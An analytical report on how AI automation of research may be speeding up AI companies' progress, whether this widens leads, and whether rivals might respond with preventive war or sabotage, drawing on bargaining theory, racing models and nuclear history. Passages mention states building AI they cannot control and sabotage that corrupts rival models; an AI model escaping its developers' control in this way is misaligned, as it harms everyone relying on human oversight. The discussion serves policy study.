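Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. If a researcher spends half her week coding and AI makes that part eight times faster, she finishes the same project only about 1.8 times as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. The gain is smaller if she spends less of her time coding. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the company has already run into it, with review now the bottleneck because Claude produces code faster than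 people can review it.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied several standard economic models to the eightfold increase, and each implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. This result assumes that a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025, which is doubtful if agents write longer programs for the same job. Some of his METR colleagues disagree with him.

METR asked experienced open-source developers to work on real tasks and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. In early 2025, AI made the tasks take 19% longer. When METR (2026) repeated the study with later tools, returning developers took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% less. The uncertainty ranges for both estimates include no effect. For returning developers, the range runs from 38% less time to 9% more.

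Even taking 18% less time makes developers only about 1.2 times as fast. The true gain could be much larger, because the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI were more likely to drop out of the experiment. Someone who relies on agents every day may not want to do half her tasks without them. The participants also weren't working at AI companies with unreleased models.

People's own estimates are higher. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. During METR's assessment of Anthropic, employees using the best internal model estimated, on average, that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast.

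### Whether AI has sped up progress

In September 2026, before METR published that estimate, the evidence for a large speed-up seemed weak. The technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback loop would need to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. According to the Noahpinion post *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Naam reads OpenAI's data as showing that AI can still automate only short chunks of the research process and that progress shows no sign of accelerating.

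Naam's shortfall looks much larger than Cunningham and colleagues', but much of the difference could come from the productivity figure. If the true gain were 1.5-fold instead of the fourfold gain Anthropic's staff reported, Cunningham and colleagues' calculation would put the loop at about a sixth of the strength it needs, which is within Naam's range.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical report released with the model in September, found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress due to AI. According to thezvi, the card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

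Six weeks later, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, the kind that benchmarks can score. It is based partly on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, on which scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025.

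METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models depends on how METR does the analysis. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable choices give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the 1.4 figure. Earlier scores for Anthropic's models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

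Progress can also speed up without automation. Epoch AI found that an earlier acceleration across three measures of capability was best described by two separate trends, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. The reasoning models improved two to three times as fast. So people could have produced a large acceleration by finding a better way to train and run models. METR thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025.

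METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. If Anthropic's pace has risen from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 0.8 of the increase, the company would be moving at 1.2 without AI. The research speed-up is then 2 divided by 1.2, or about 1.7.

A figure of 1.7 fits the Opus 5.5 card, which reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 but no sustained doubling due to AI. The two assessments may differ more about how much of the progress to credit to AI than about how fast it is. The uncertainty extends well past a doubling, though. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early warning threshold for research automation in mid-July.

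Readers can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including, according to thezvi, its analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow further progress. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own, but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR is independent of Anthropic and took no payment for the work, so its judgement carries more weight than the company's own figures, but it relied on data that Anthropic collected and chose to share.

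The second claim, that automating research speeds up AI progress, therefore has moderate support at one company and on measurable tasks. The experiments on individual developers neither confirm nor contradict it, because they involved different people and weaker models.

### Whether leads are widening

A speed-up of this size would widen a lead measured in capability even if every company had it. At 15 index points a year, a seven-week lead equals about two points. If the leader and the follower both progressed twice as fast and stayed seven weeks apart, the lead would be about four points. That is still smaller than the uncertainty in most models' scores, so outsiders might not notice the change.

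A lead measured in time also grows only if one company benefits more from automation than its rival, and there is no clear public evidence of this among the leading companies. Anthropic and OpenAI both reported rapid growth in research automation during 2026, and their best released models were almost level in June. The longer lags of open-weight models fit the third claim somewhat better, but they could equally reflect differences in chips and money. Open-weight developers mostly have fewer advanced chips than the American leaders, and this shortage would hold them back even if no company used AI in research.

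The third claim lacks a series of internal scores from two or more rivals on the same dates. Anthropic told METR that its redactions aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If the redactions work, they slow the copying that would otherwise narrow the gap between developers, and they make it harder for outsiders to tell how wide that gap is.

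## Strategic theory of racing and preventive attack

A government that can't tell how far ahead a foreign AI developer is must still decide how to respond. It might attack even if it believes the developer means no harm, because the developer can't make a binding promise not to use the strength it will have later.

War destroys things that both sides value, so before any war there should be some settlement that would leave both better off than fighting would. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why rational governments sometimes fail to reach one. First, governments know things about their own strength and resolve that they have reasons to hide or exaggerate, so they may misjudge each other. Second, even governments that understand each other perfectly may be unable to rely on each other's promises, because no court or police force can enforce them. This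 is called a *commitment problem*.

Fearon traces preventive war to a commitment problem. A rising state can promise to be generous later, but by then it will be strong enough to break the promise. The declining state knows this and may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

### A worked example

Suppose a leader and its rival share a prize worth 1 in each of two periods, and a war in the first period decides who gets the prize in both. The rival would win with a probability of 0.7 now but only 0.2 later, once AI has made the leader stronger. Each side loses 0.1 a period by fighting.

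If the rival attacks now, it can expect 0.6 in each period, or 1.2 in total. If it waits, the leader can give it at most the whole prize now, worth 1. In the second period the rival could get only 0.1 by fighting, so the leader has no reason to offer more. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.1, and the rival attacks. If its later chance of winning were 0.4, peace could be worth 1.3, and it would wait.

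The leader can expect only 0.4 from the war. If the leader instead gave the rival 0.65 of the prize in each period, the rival would get 1.3 and the leader 0.7, so both would do better than by fighting. But in the second period, the leader could keep 0.9 instead of 0.35, and the rival would be too weak to stop it.

The example doesn't depend on malice. Fearon points out that the declining state fears "the peace it will have to accept" once the other side has grown stronger, even if it doesn't expect a later attack. A well-meaning leading state would still drive a harder bargain over trade or disputed territory when it could, and officials who make a promise today can't guarantee that their successors will keep it.

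The leader can also gain by limiting its future strength. Suppose it does so, and the rival's later chance of winning is 0.4 instead of 0.2. To prevent an attack, the leader must still give the rival 1.2 in total, for example 0.9 now and 0.3 later. The leader keeps 0.8, twice what it could expect from a war. Fearon notes that a rising state can have an incentive to give away or limit the sources of its new strength for this reason.

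This is the best theoretical support for the fifth claim, that a leader should take precautions even if its model is aligned and secure. The argument holds only if the rival can see the restraint and believes the leader can't quickly undo it. A country can't easily get back advanced chips it has handed over, but a company can restart a paused training run the next day.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) applies the idea to the United States and examines whether American policymakers could make preventive war less likely by holding back from AI systems that would by default let the country "easily trample" its adversaries. They might not need to remove all suspicion, since a modest increase in the adversaries' confidence could be enough to keep them from going to war. In the worked example, the rival prefers to wait once its chance of winning later rises above 0.3. The paper presents restraint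 only as an option worth weighing against others.

### How large and how fast the shift must be

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found one mechanism behind several kinds of war, including preventive wars and wars in which striking first brings an advantage. In each case, power shifts too far and too quickly for the two sides to bargain over it. His condition for war, when side 1 is rising and side 2 is declining, is:

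δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

M₁ and M₂ are what each side could secure by fighting, and B is the value of everything the two sides will divide from now on. The factor δ, between 0 and 1, is how much they value the next period compared with this one. The left side of the condition measures how much the rising side gains in strength over one period, and the right side is what the two sides together save by not fighting. If the gain is larger than the saving, the rising side cannot credibly promise enough to keep the other side from attacking.

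For a single shift in power between patient states, the condition becomes Δ > d / (1 − d), where Δ is the rise in the leader's chance of winning and d is the share of the prize that fighting destroys. If a war would destroy 10% of the prize, a rise of more than about 11 percentage points makes attacking rational. If it would destroy a third, the rise must exceed 50 points. If it would destroy half or more, no shift in power is large enough. A full nuclear war would destroy more than half of almost anything the two sides might want, so under this model neither side has a reason to start one deliberately, however large the lead.

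The speed of the shift matters because the condition applies to each period separately. Suppose the leader's chance of winning rises by 50 percentage points in ten equal steps. If war would destroy 10% of the prize, no single 5-point step is large enough to justify an attack. The rival can accept what the leader offers now, knowing that it will be almost as strong in the next period, and may end up weak without ever having had a good time to attack.

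Research automation could therefore make war more likely just by compressing the same shift in power into fewer rounds of bargaining. However, the relevant shift is in military and political power, which may lag well behind progress in software. In a chapter for Perry World House's collection, Fearon points out that even a brilliant weapon design requires factories and thousands of small decisions before an army can use it. Those delays would give governments time to respond.

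### When the rival is unsure

The rival in the example knows how strong the leader will become, but a government watching another country's AI companies can only guess. Suppose it thinks a runaway lead would cut its later chance of winning to 0.2, and that otherwise the chance would stay at 0.7. If the leader gives up the whole prize in the first period, the rival attacks only if it puts the probability of a runaway lead above 80%. If the leader gives up only 0.7 of the prize, the rival attacks at any probability above 20%. Larger early concessions can therefore keep the peace even when the rival thinks a runaway lead is likely.

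Secrecy makes those suspicions hard to settle. A leader can't convince rivals that its lead is small by saying so, because it would have the same reason to say so if the lead were large. Offering proof can also mean giving up an advantage. Fearon describes how Japan, before its war with Russia in 1904, could not have shown that it was likely to fight well without revealing how it planned to win. An AI company has a similar problem, since evidence of how well its automated research works could help competitors copy it.

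*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies both of Fearon's explanations for war, private information and the commitment problem, to the period before one state develops superintelligence. It concludes that both create a significant risk of war, especially the commitment problem.

### Whether nuclear weapons remove the motive

Fearon himself is more sceptical. In his Perry World House chapter, he argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines broadly enough to include superintelligence, is unlikely to help its owner take large amounts of territory from a nuclear-armed state. To do that safely, the owner would have to either destroy that state's nuclear weapons in one strike or build a nearly perfect defence against them.

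A disarming strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stockpiles and destroy them all at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole plan in advance. The defender could add decoys, move weapons at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a desperate enemy from smuggling bombs into the country or releasing them from underwater vehicles near its ports. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, whose economy is tiny compared with those of its adversaries but whose small arsenal makes it quite safe from invasion.

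In the worked example's terms, nuclear weapons keep the rival's later chance of winning from collapsing when its survival is at stake. They also make all-out war too destructive to be worth starting. A government that understood both points would have little reason to attack just because another country was ahead in AI.

The protection is weaker for disputes over less vital interests. Fearon accepts that better targeting could help an early adopter of AGI seize or hold marginal territory, for example in a Chinese attack on Taiwan. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that an AI race would make a Taiwan crisis more likely to turn into war. If AGI made it harder for a country to retaliate with its present forces, Fearon expects the country to respond with a costly and possibly dangerous arms race.

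Karl Mueller, another contributor to the Perry World House collection, distinguishes the strategic reality from leaders' perceptions of it. Even if a disarming strike is technically infeasible, fear of one could lead a government to attack. A commentary published by LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that the winner of the race won't rule the world if nuclear deterrence survives AGI, and that there is grave danger whoever wins if it doesn't.

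Fearon's case against an AI-enabled conquest of a nuclear power is strong, but it doesn't rule out preventive attack. It concerns what a leader could do with its lead, which a rival may overestimate. A rival also has less drastic ways to attack than starting a war.

### How racing changes safety

A rival that doesn't attack may try to catch up by taking fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this choice, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a less capable team can beat a more capable one by choosing a lower s.

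The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then worked out how much safety each team would choose if every team responded as well as it could to the others' choices. The table applies their formulas to teams whose capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2, so differences in ability can matter up to twice as much as abandoning safety altogether. The percentages are the chances of disaster.

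| Teams | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Adding teams makes every case in the table more dangerous, and reducing enmity makes most of them safer. Armstrong and colleagues found one exception, where extra teams can reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. Only weak teams take large risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race.

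More surprisingly, knowing about capabilities can lead teams to cut safety. A team that knows nothing about anyone's capability has little reason to think a small cut in safety will change who wins. Teams that discover they are nearly level have a strong reason to cut safety, and each cut by one puts pressure on the other to do the same.

When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety has a simple formula:

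s = lead / enmity, up to a maximum of 1

At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.8 ahead can choose a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20% chance of disaster. A leader that is only 0.1 ahead chooses 0.1, which leaves a 90% chance. If that leader were any more careful, the second team could win by abandoning its own precautions. A team with a large lead can therefore be cautious without risking defeat, but in a close race this is possible only if its rivals also slow down.

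In Armstrong and colleagues' model a wide lead makes the world safer, while in Fearon's it can start a war. The results differ because the teams in the first model can't attack one another, and the only possible disaster comes from the winner's own AI. A leader facing both dangers could use part of its lead to take precautions instead of getting further ahead. This would reduce the risk of an accident and give its rivals less to fear, provided it didn't fall behind.

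The two theories also have different implications for openness. Publishing the size of a lead might calm a government that imagines a larger one, but it could also tell two companies that they are almost level. The percentages are not forecasts, because each team in the model makes one choice with a fixed capability. Research automation would let capability grow during the race, and real companies face laws, customers and employees who may object to recklessness. The model is more useful for showing that the same company might behave very differently with a lead of two years than with one of two weeks.

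### Deterrence by sabotage

Preventive attacks can stop well short of war. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that governments would threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the research organisation RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) describe a system in which any aggressive bid for AI dominance would meet preventive sabotage.

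Preventive attacks could include cyberattacks on data centres and physical strikes on computing and energy infrastructure, according to Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) arranges such measures on a ladder that also includes corrupting a rival's models and destroying its supply of chips. It adds that governments might sabotage a project because they feared its lead or because they expected it to lose control of its AI.

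Ideally nobody would have to attack, because each government would know that an all-out race would bring sabotage and would therefore police its own developers. In the worked example, this corresponds to a leader limiting its future strength to avoid an attack.

Powell's condition helps explain why sabotage may tempt a government that would never start a war. Suppose an operation destroys 1% of what is at stake but has a 10% chance of escalating into a war that destroys 90%. The expected loss is about 10%, so an 11-point shift in power could justify the operation if it settled the contest. But sabotage usually only delays a rival, so the saboteur gains less than in the model and may have to attack again.

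A state that threatens sabotage must also be able to tell when a rival's project has become dangerous. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but the pictures can't show whether its chips are serving customers or running automated researchers. In the Perry World House collection, Miles Brundage doubts that outside signals alone can show whether computing power has a civilian or a military use.

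As a partial answer, he suggests that inspectors could ask owners to account for most of their computing power, since chips can perform only a limited number of calculations per second and relatively few companies make the most advanced ones. This would work better as part of an agreement than as a way to spy on an unwilling rival. Inspectors would also need to distinguish automated AI research from other uses of the same chips. If the decisive change took place inside existing data centres, a government might miss it, or might attack much too early to avoid missing it.

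Even a government that could see all of a rival's AI research would need to decide which developments to punish. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that states' red lines on AI are unclear, although a lead of several months could give one side a massive strategic advantage. Nuclear deterrence can rely on a visible event such as a missile launch, but research automation has no equivalent. The share of research that AI leads rises gradually, and no percentage is an obvious threshold.

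*Against racing to AGI* makes the related criticism that MAIM can slow AI development without escalation only if the important governments already share certain beliefs about it. If one of them doesn't realise that a project has crossed a line, that government will treat sabotage of the project as unprovoked aggression. The paper warns that, as in nuclear security, there is always "someone who doesn't get the word".

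Governments could reduce this confusion by announcing their policies. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States combine a detailed, mostly classified plan with a shorter public statement about how it would respond to attacks on American AI. But the plan is meant to deter the sabotage on which MAIM relies. If Washington convinces Beijing that it will retaliate for any attack on a data centre, Beijing's threat to attack one becomes less believable. Brundage suggests reconciling the two by having a coalition threaten action only against projects that break safety and security standards agreed in advance, though those standards don't yet exist.

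Attribution is another difficulty. Mueller points out that cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination can remain covert, which weakens any threat to punish them. The victim may not even know it was attacked, since training runs also fail because of ordinary mistakes. Secrecy can help prevent escalation if it lets the victim avoid a public response. But a company that blames a failed run on a software bug will fix the bug and carry on, so covert sabotage may not provide the warning that deterrence depends on.

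Once attacks begin, they may escalate. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* warns that AI-enabled operations below the level of war could turn a minor crisis into a major one without the usual stages in between. *Against racing to AGI* accepts that the risk of escalation is a serious disadvantage of MAIM, but adds that an unrestrained race would also carry this risk.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) use a similar comparison to answer critics. They think no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage, so capable nations would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone adopted MAIM as a policy. On this view, the useful question is which measures would make those threats stabilising. This is a good reply to critics who assume the alternative is peaceful competition. It is weaker against Lonergan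 (2025), who cites the idea of disarming preventive strikes as an example of hype about military AI in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*. If governments don't expect superintelligence to be decisive, they have much less reason to threaten sabotage.

Some of the critics at RAND want to reduce the need for threats of preventive war. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend greater resilience instead of an all-out race driven by the belief that the first state to reach AGI will gain a lasting advantage. Another RAND analysis suggests that firms or nations that lose the race to advanced AI could still pull ahead later if they withstood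 disruption better.

In the worked example, resilience would raise the rival's later chance of winning, making waiting more attractive. It has an advantage over a promise from the leader because the rival can build it itself. Backup power and hardened networks help a country survive an attack, but they do little for one that fears slow economic or diplomatic decline.

### Whether racing defeats its own purpose

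MAIM assumes that governments want to race and need threats to stop them. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) question whether racing would serve governments' interests. The usual case for an American race to superintelligence assumes that the technology would bring a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman argue that the same assumptions make the race extremely dangerous. A rival that expected to lose everything would have good reason to start a war, and both sides might build systems they couldn't control. Victory could also undermine liberal democracy in the country that won.

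They conclude that governments face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same.

Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 3, winning a race alone at 2, a race between both sides at 1, and holding back alone at 0. It should hold back if it thinks the other side is more than 50% likely to do the same. If winning alone is worth 4 instead, it should race whatever the other side does. The dispute therefore depends on how a government ranks winning alone against a world in which nobody builds superintelligence. An official who expects to win quickly and keep control of the system will rank winning alone higher than one who expects a war or an accident.

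*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. That conclusion is more hopeful than one that depends on goodwill, but a moratorium would also have to hold up when countries can hide their research. Fearon doubts that a few states would struggle to avoid war if coordination were their only problem, since they could simply talk. But talking isn't enough if one side can secretly build up its lead while the other holds back, so each would need evidence about the other's research as well as a promise.

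While it lasted, a moratorium that both sides could verify would slow the race and stop the shift in power, which would remove the reason for a preventive attack. If the moratorium broke down, the side that could restart its research faster might regain its lead very quickly, and the other side would know this in advance.

### When a company's lead becomes a country's lead

The race model fits rivalry between companies fairly well, but the commitment problem mainly concerns states. Fearon compares states to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace but can't trust each other without a sheriff. Companies in the same country do have a sheriff, because courts can enforce their agreements and the police will intervene if one attacks another's data centre. A company worried about a competitor's lead is more likely to hire away the competitor's staff or release a model before it is ready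 than to attack. A government can also restrain all the companies under its authority at once.

When governments start to treat a company's lead as national power, rivalry between companies becomes rivalry between states, and a company may become part of an international conflict without choosing to. Governments might see the lead this way if the armed forces rely on the company's models, or if foreign officials expect the company's government to take control of them in a crisis. A promise to retaliate for attacks on the company, of the kind that *AI Security Priorities* recommends, would make the link between company and state explicit. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* asks whether AI companies and their scientists would become legal targets in a war if their systems helped with fighting or important logistics.

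A foreign government cares much more about the gap between the best AI available to each country than about which American company is ahead. In Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI and Anthropic were only weeks apart, while the Chinese developers Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek were months behind. On these figures, the pressure to cut back on safety is strongest between American companies, but the motive for preventive attack depends on the larger gap between the United States and China.

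This limits what one company can achieve by slowing down. If an American competitor takes its place within weeks, the Chinese government faces almost the same gap as before. The company's restraint would make a preventive attack less likely only if it was also well ahead of its American competitors, or if they slowed down too. A company also cannot promise how its own government will use the technology. A pledge never to help coerce another country would reassure that country only if the company could refuse an order from the US government.

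In the Perry World House collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to enforce standards, such as distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks, that make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Companies might join to keep access to valuable markets. The proposal could reassure governments about existing weapons, but automated AI research looks like civilian work until someone puts its results to military use, so a company could comply while its lead kept growing.

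## Evidence from past weapons leads and simulated AI races

The best-known historical parallel to a runaway lead is the American monopoly on the atomic bomb, which lasted from the summer of 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. American officials expected to lose the monopoly, so they faced the same choice as the declining state in Fearon's theory.

But the roles were the reverse of those in the argument about AI, because the leader had a reason to attack while the follower was catching up. Having bombs also didn't help the United States invent better ones faster, so its lead did not reinforce itself. The monopoly can show how governments behave when they expect power to shift, but it is weaker evidence of how anyone would respond to a lead that keeps growing.

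### The American nuclear monopoly

Several prominent people wanted to use the monopoly while it lasted. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the Manhattan Project, argued soon after the war that if the United States were realistic, it would not let any country outside its alliances make atomic weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the West to threaten war unless Moscow accepted international control of atomic energy. Winston Churchill, then leader of the opposition, urged Parliament in January 1948 to bring matters to a head with the Soviet government before it was too late.

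The historian Marc Trachtenberg, who called the American nuclear advantage "a wasting asset", found that thinking about preventive war was surprisingly common in the first decade after Hiroshima. The military historian Gentile also describes it as widespread, and adds that American leaders were often cryptic about it because attacking first violated a powerful national ideal.

They also had practical reasons for restraint. The United States had only nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later, and the air force was struggling to work out how to deliver them. In May 1949 a military committee concluded that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union, whose army could meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe. In the terms of Powell's model, a war would have brought heavy losses and might not have stopped the shift in power.

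American intelligence also expected the Soviet Union to take longer to build a bomb. In July 1949 the CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb the following month.

After that, calls for preventive war grew louder. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said publicly that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the administration disowned his speech. Days later the air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week. The timing fits the theory, which predicts more interest in attacking as the chance to do so shrinks. But the Korean War had begun in June and would have made Americans more willing to consider a larger war anyway. Truman rejected preventive war, and by the end of 1954 Eisenhower had ruled it out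 as formal policy.

The Soviet Union raced to catch up with the United States. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin's government set up a special committee to build a bomb, and the first Soviet device closely copied a design supplied by spies inside the Manhattan Project. Stalin played down the bomb's importance in public, and in 1948 he blockaded West Berlin while the United States still had its monopoly. The United States had a four-year lead in the most powerful weapon yet built, but this did not let it impose its will on everyone else.

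In 1946, the United States offered to give up its lead in nuclear weapons. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have controlled atomic energy, and the United States would have scrapped its bombs once inspections were working. The Soviet government wanted it to scrap the bombs first. The talks failed partly because of the commitment problem, since neither side would rely on the other's promise. An offer of restraint from a leading AI developer could fail for the same reason if the developer kept its advantage until the agreement was fully in place.

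### How often governments have attacked nuclear programmes

Countries have attacked nuclear facilities or materials in states without nuclear weapons more than a dozen times since 1941, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. Many of these attacks took place during wars that had started for other reasons, as when Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s. In 1942 and 1943, British commandos and Allied aircraft attacked a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway that the Allies considered the main chokepoint of the German bomb programme.

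The Allied raids in Norway resemble the AI argument more closely than most later cases, because many Allied scientists feared that Germany was ahead, though it was far behind. Since the two sides were already at war, the raids show that a suspected lead can determine what a government attacks, but not that it can start a war.

The table lists the main cases that Fuhrmann describes outside full-scale wars.

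| Date | Country considering force | Target | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1960s | United States | China | No attack |
| 1967 | Egypt | Israel | No attack on the Dimona reactor |
| 1969 | Soviet Union | China, already nuclear-armed | No attack on nuclear sites |
| 1970s | Soviet Union | South Africa | Sought American help and did not get it |
| 1981 | Israel | Iraq | Destroyed the Osirak reactor |
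| 1982–87 | India | Pakistan | Approved a raid, then called it off |
| 1984 | Pakistan | India | No attack |
| 1991 | South Korea | North Korea | No attack |
| 1993 and 1998 | United States, joined by Britain in 1998 | Iraq | Struck sites after disputes over inspections |
| 1994 | United States | North Korea | Reached a diplomatic agreement |
| 2007 | Israel | Syria | Destroyed a reactor before it began operating |

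Governments attacked in three of the 11 cases in the table. The true proportion is probably lower, because historians are more likely to know about a raid than about a secret plan that nobody carried out. In another case, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment plants in June 2025.

A count of bombings also leaves out covert sabotage. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian centrifuges, and Iran had replaced about a thousand of them by the time outside researchers identified the worm in 2010. Stuxnet is closer than a bombing to what most advocates of deterrence by sabotage have in mind, and it did not start a war.

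Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected all the cases they could identify from 1941 to 2000 in which a country attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. Their statistical tests supported three explanations: the two countries had a history of violent conflict, the target had a highly autocratic government, and the two countries' foreign-policy interests diverged.

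The estimated effect of past conflict was nearly three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. In 2020, Fox and colleagues got the same estimate when they reran the analysis with Fuhrmann and Kreps's data and code. That confirms the calculation, but it doesn't test whether other researchers would have chosen and classified the cases the same way.

Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that governments were willing to accept serious consequences, and that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter them. Fuhrmann's account of individual cases seems to conflict with this. The United States spared Chinese and North Korean facilities partly because of the expected military consequences, and India called off its raid partly because it feared condemnation.

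Both findings could be correct, because the data include plans as well as attacks. A government that plans a raid and then drops it because of the likely consequences still counts as having seriously considered one. The statistics are therefore better evidence of what makes governments want to attack than of what makes them go ahead.

Fuhrmann notes that every strike on a country without nuclear weapons hit a non-democratic one. If this pattern carried over to AI, a Chinese lead would be more likely to provoke an American attack than an American lead would be to provoke a Chinese one. But the pattern may partly reflect which countries had the aircraft and the opportunity to attack, since Egypt and Pakistan both considered attacking democracies.

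### Why the United States did not attack China

President Kennedy feared a Chinese bomb enough to consider force. His administration's options included tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs, according to Fuhrmann. In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet Union would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

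Other officials doubted that the bomb would matter enough to justify an attack. A State Department study in 1964 concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would do little to change the military balance, because American forces would remain vastly stronger. On September 15, President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack. China exploded its first bomb a month later.

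The United States had satellite photographs of China's nuclear test site but still misjudged the programme. In August 1964, intelligence analysts considered a test unlikely before the end of the year. They had expected a plutonium bomb, but China used enriched uranium. A raid on the suspected plutonium plant might have missed the plant that enriched the uranium.

These deliberations support Powell's point that the size of the shift in power matters. Officials decided not to attack after they came to believe that the shift would be small and that an attack would have serious drawbacks. A government that expected a rival's AI lead to become permanent could not reassure itself that the shift would be small.

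### What Israel's strike on Osirak achieved

Israel came to the opposite conclusion about Iraq. France had supplied the Osirak reactor for peaceful purposes, and international inspectors monitored it. But Iraq had fought Israel in 1948 and 1973, and Prime Minister Menachem Begin believed that Saddam Hussein would use the reactor to build several bombs and destroy Israel. Iraq's programme also had a single main chokepoint, so one successful raid could set it back.

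Israeli leaders wanted to attack the Iraqi reactor before it started up, because bombing it once it was running could spread radioactive material over Baghdad. On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed it, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

It is unclear whether the raid slowed Iraq down. Kreps and Fuhrmann's *Attacking the Atom* cites earlier studies by Dan Reiter and by Richard Betts ("The Osirak Fallacy"), who both doubted that the raid was as successful as people often assumed. In 2011, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer published research drawing on Iraqi sources that strengthened those doubts. She found that Iraq's nuclear effort had been disorganised before 1981, with no dedicated weapons programme. After the raid, Saddam approved a secret weapons programme based on enriching uranium.

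By the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq was close to being able to build a nuclear bomb. American aircraft bombed many of its nuclear sites during the war but missed others, partly because the United States did not know about them. The raid on Osirak had blocked one route to a bomb but given Iraq a reason to pursue another in secret. The raid may still have reduced the danger for the first few years afterward, since nobody can know what Saddam would have done with a working reactor.

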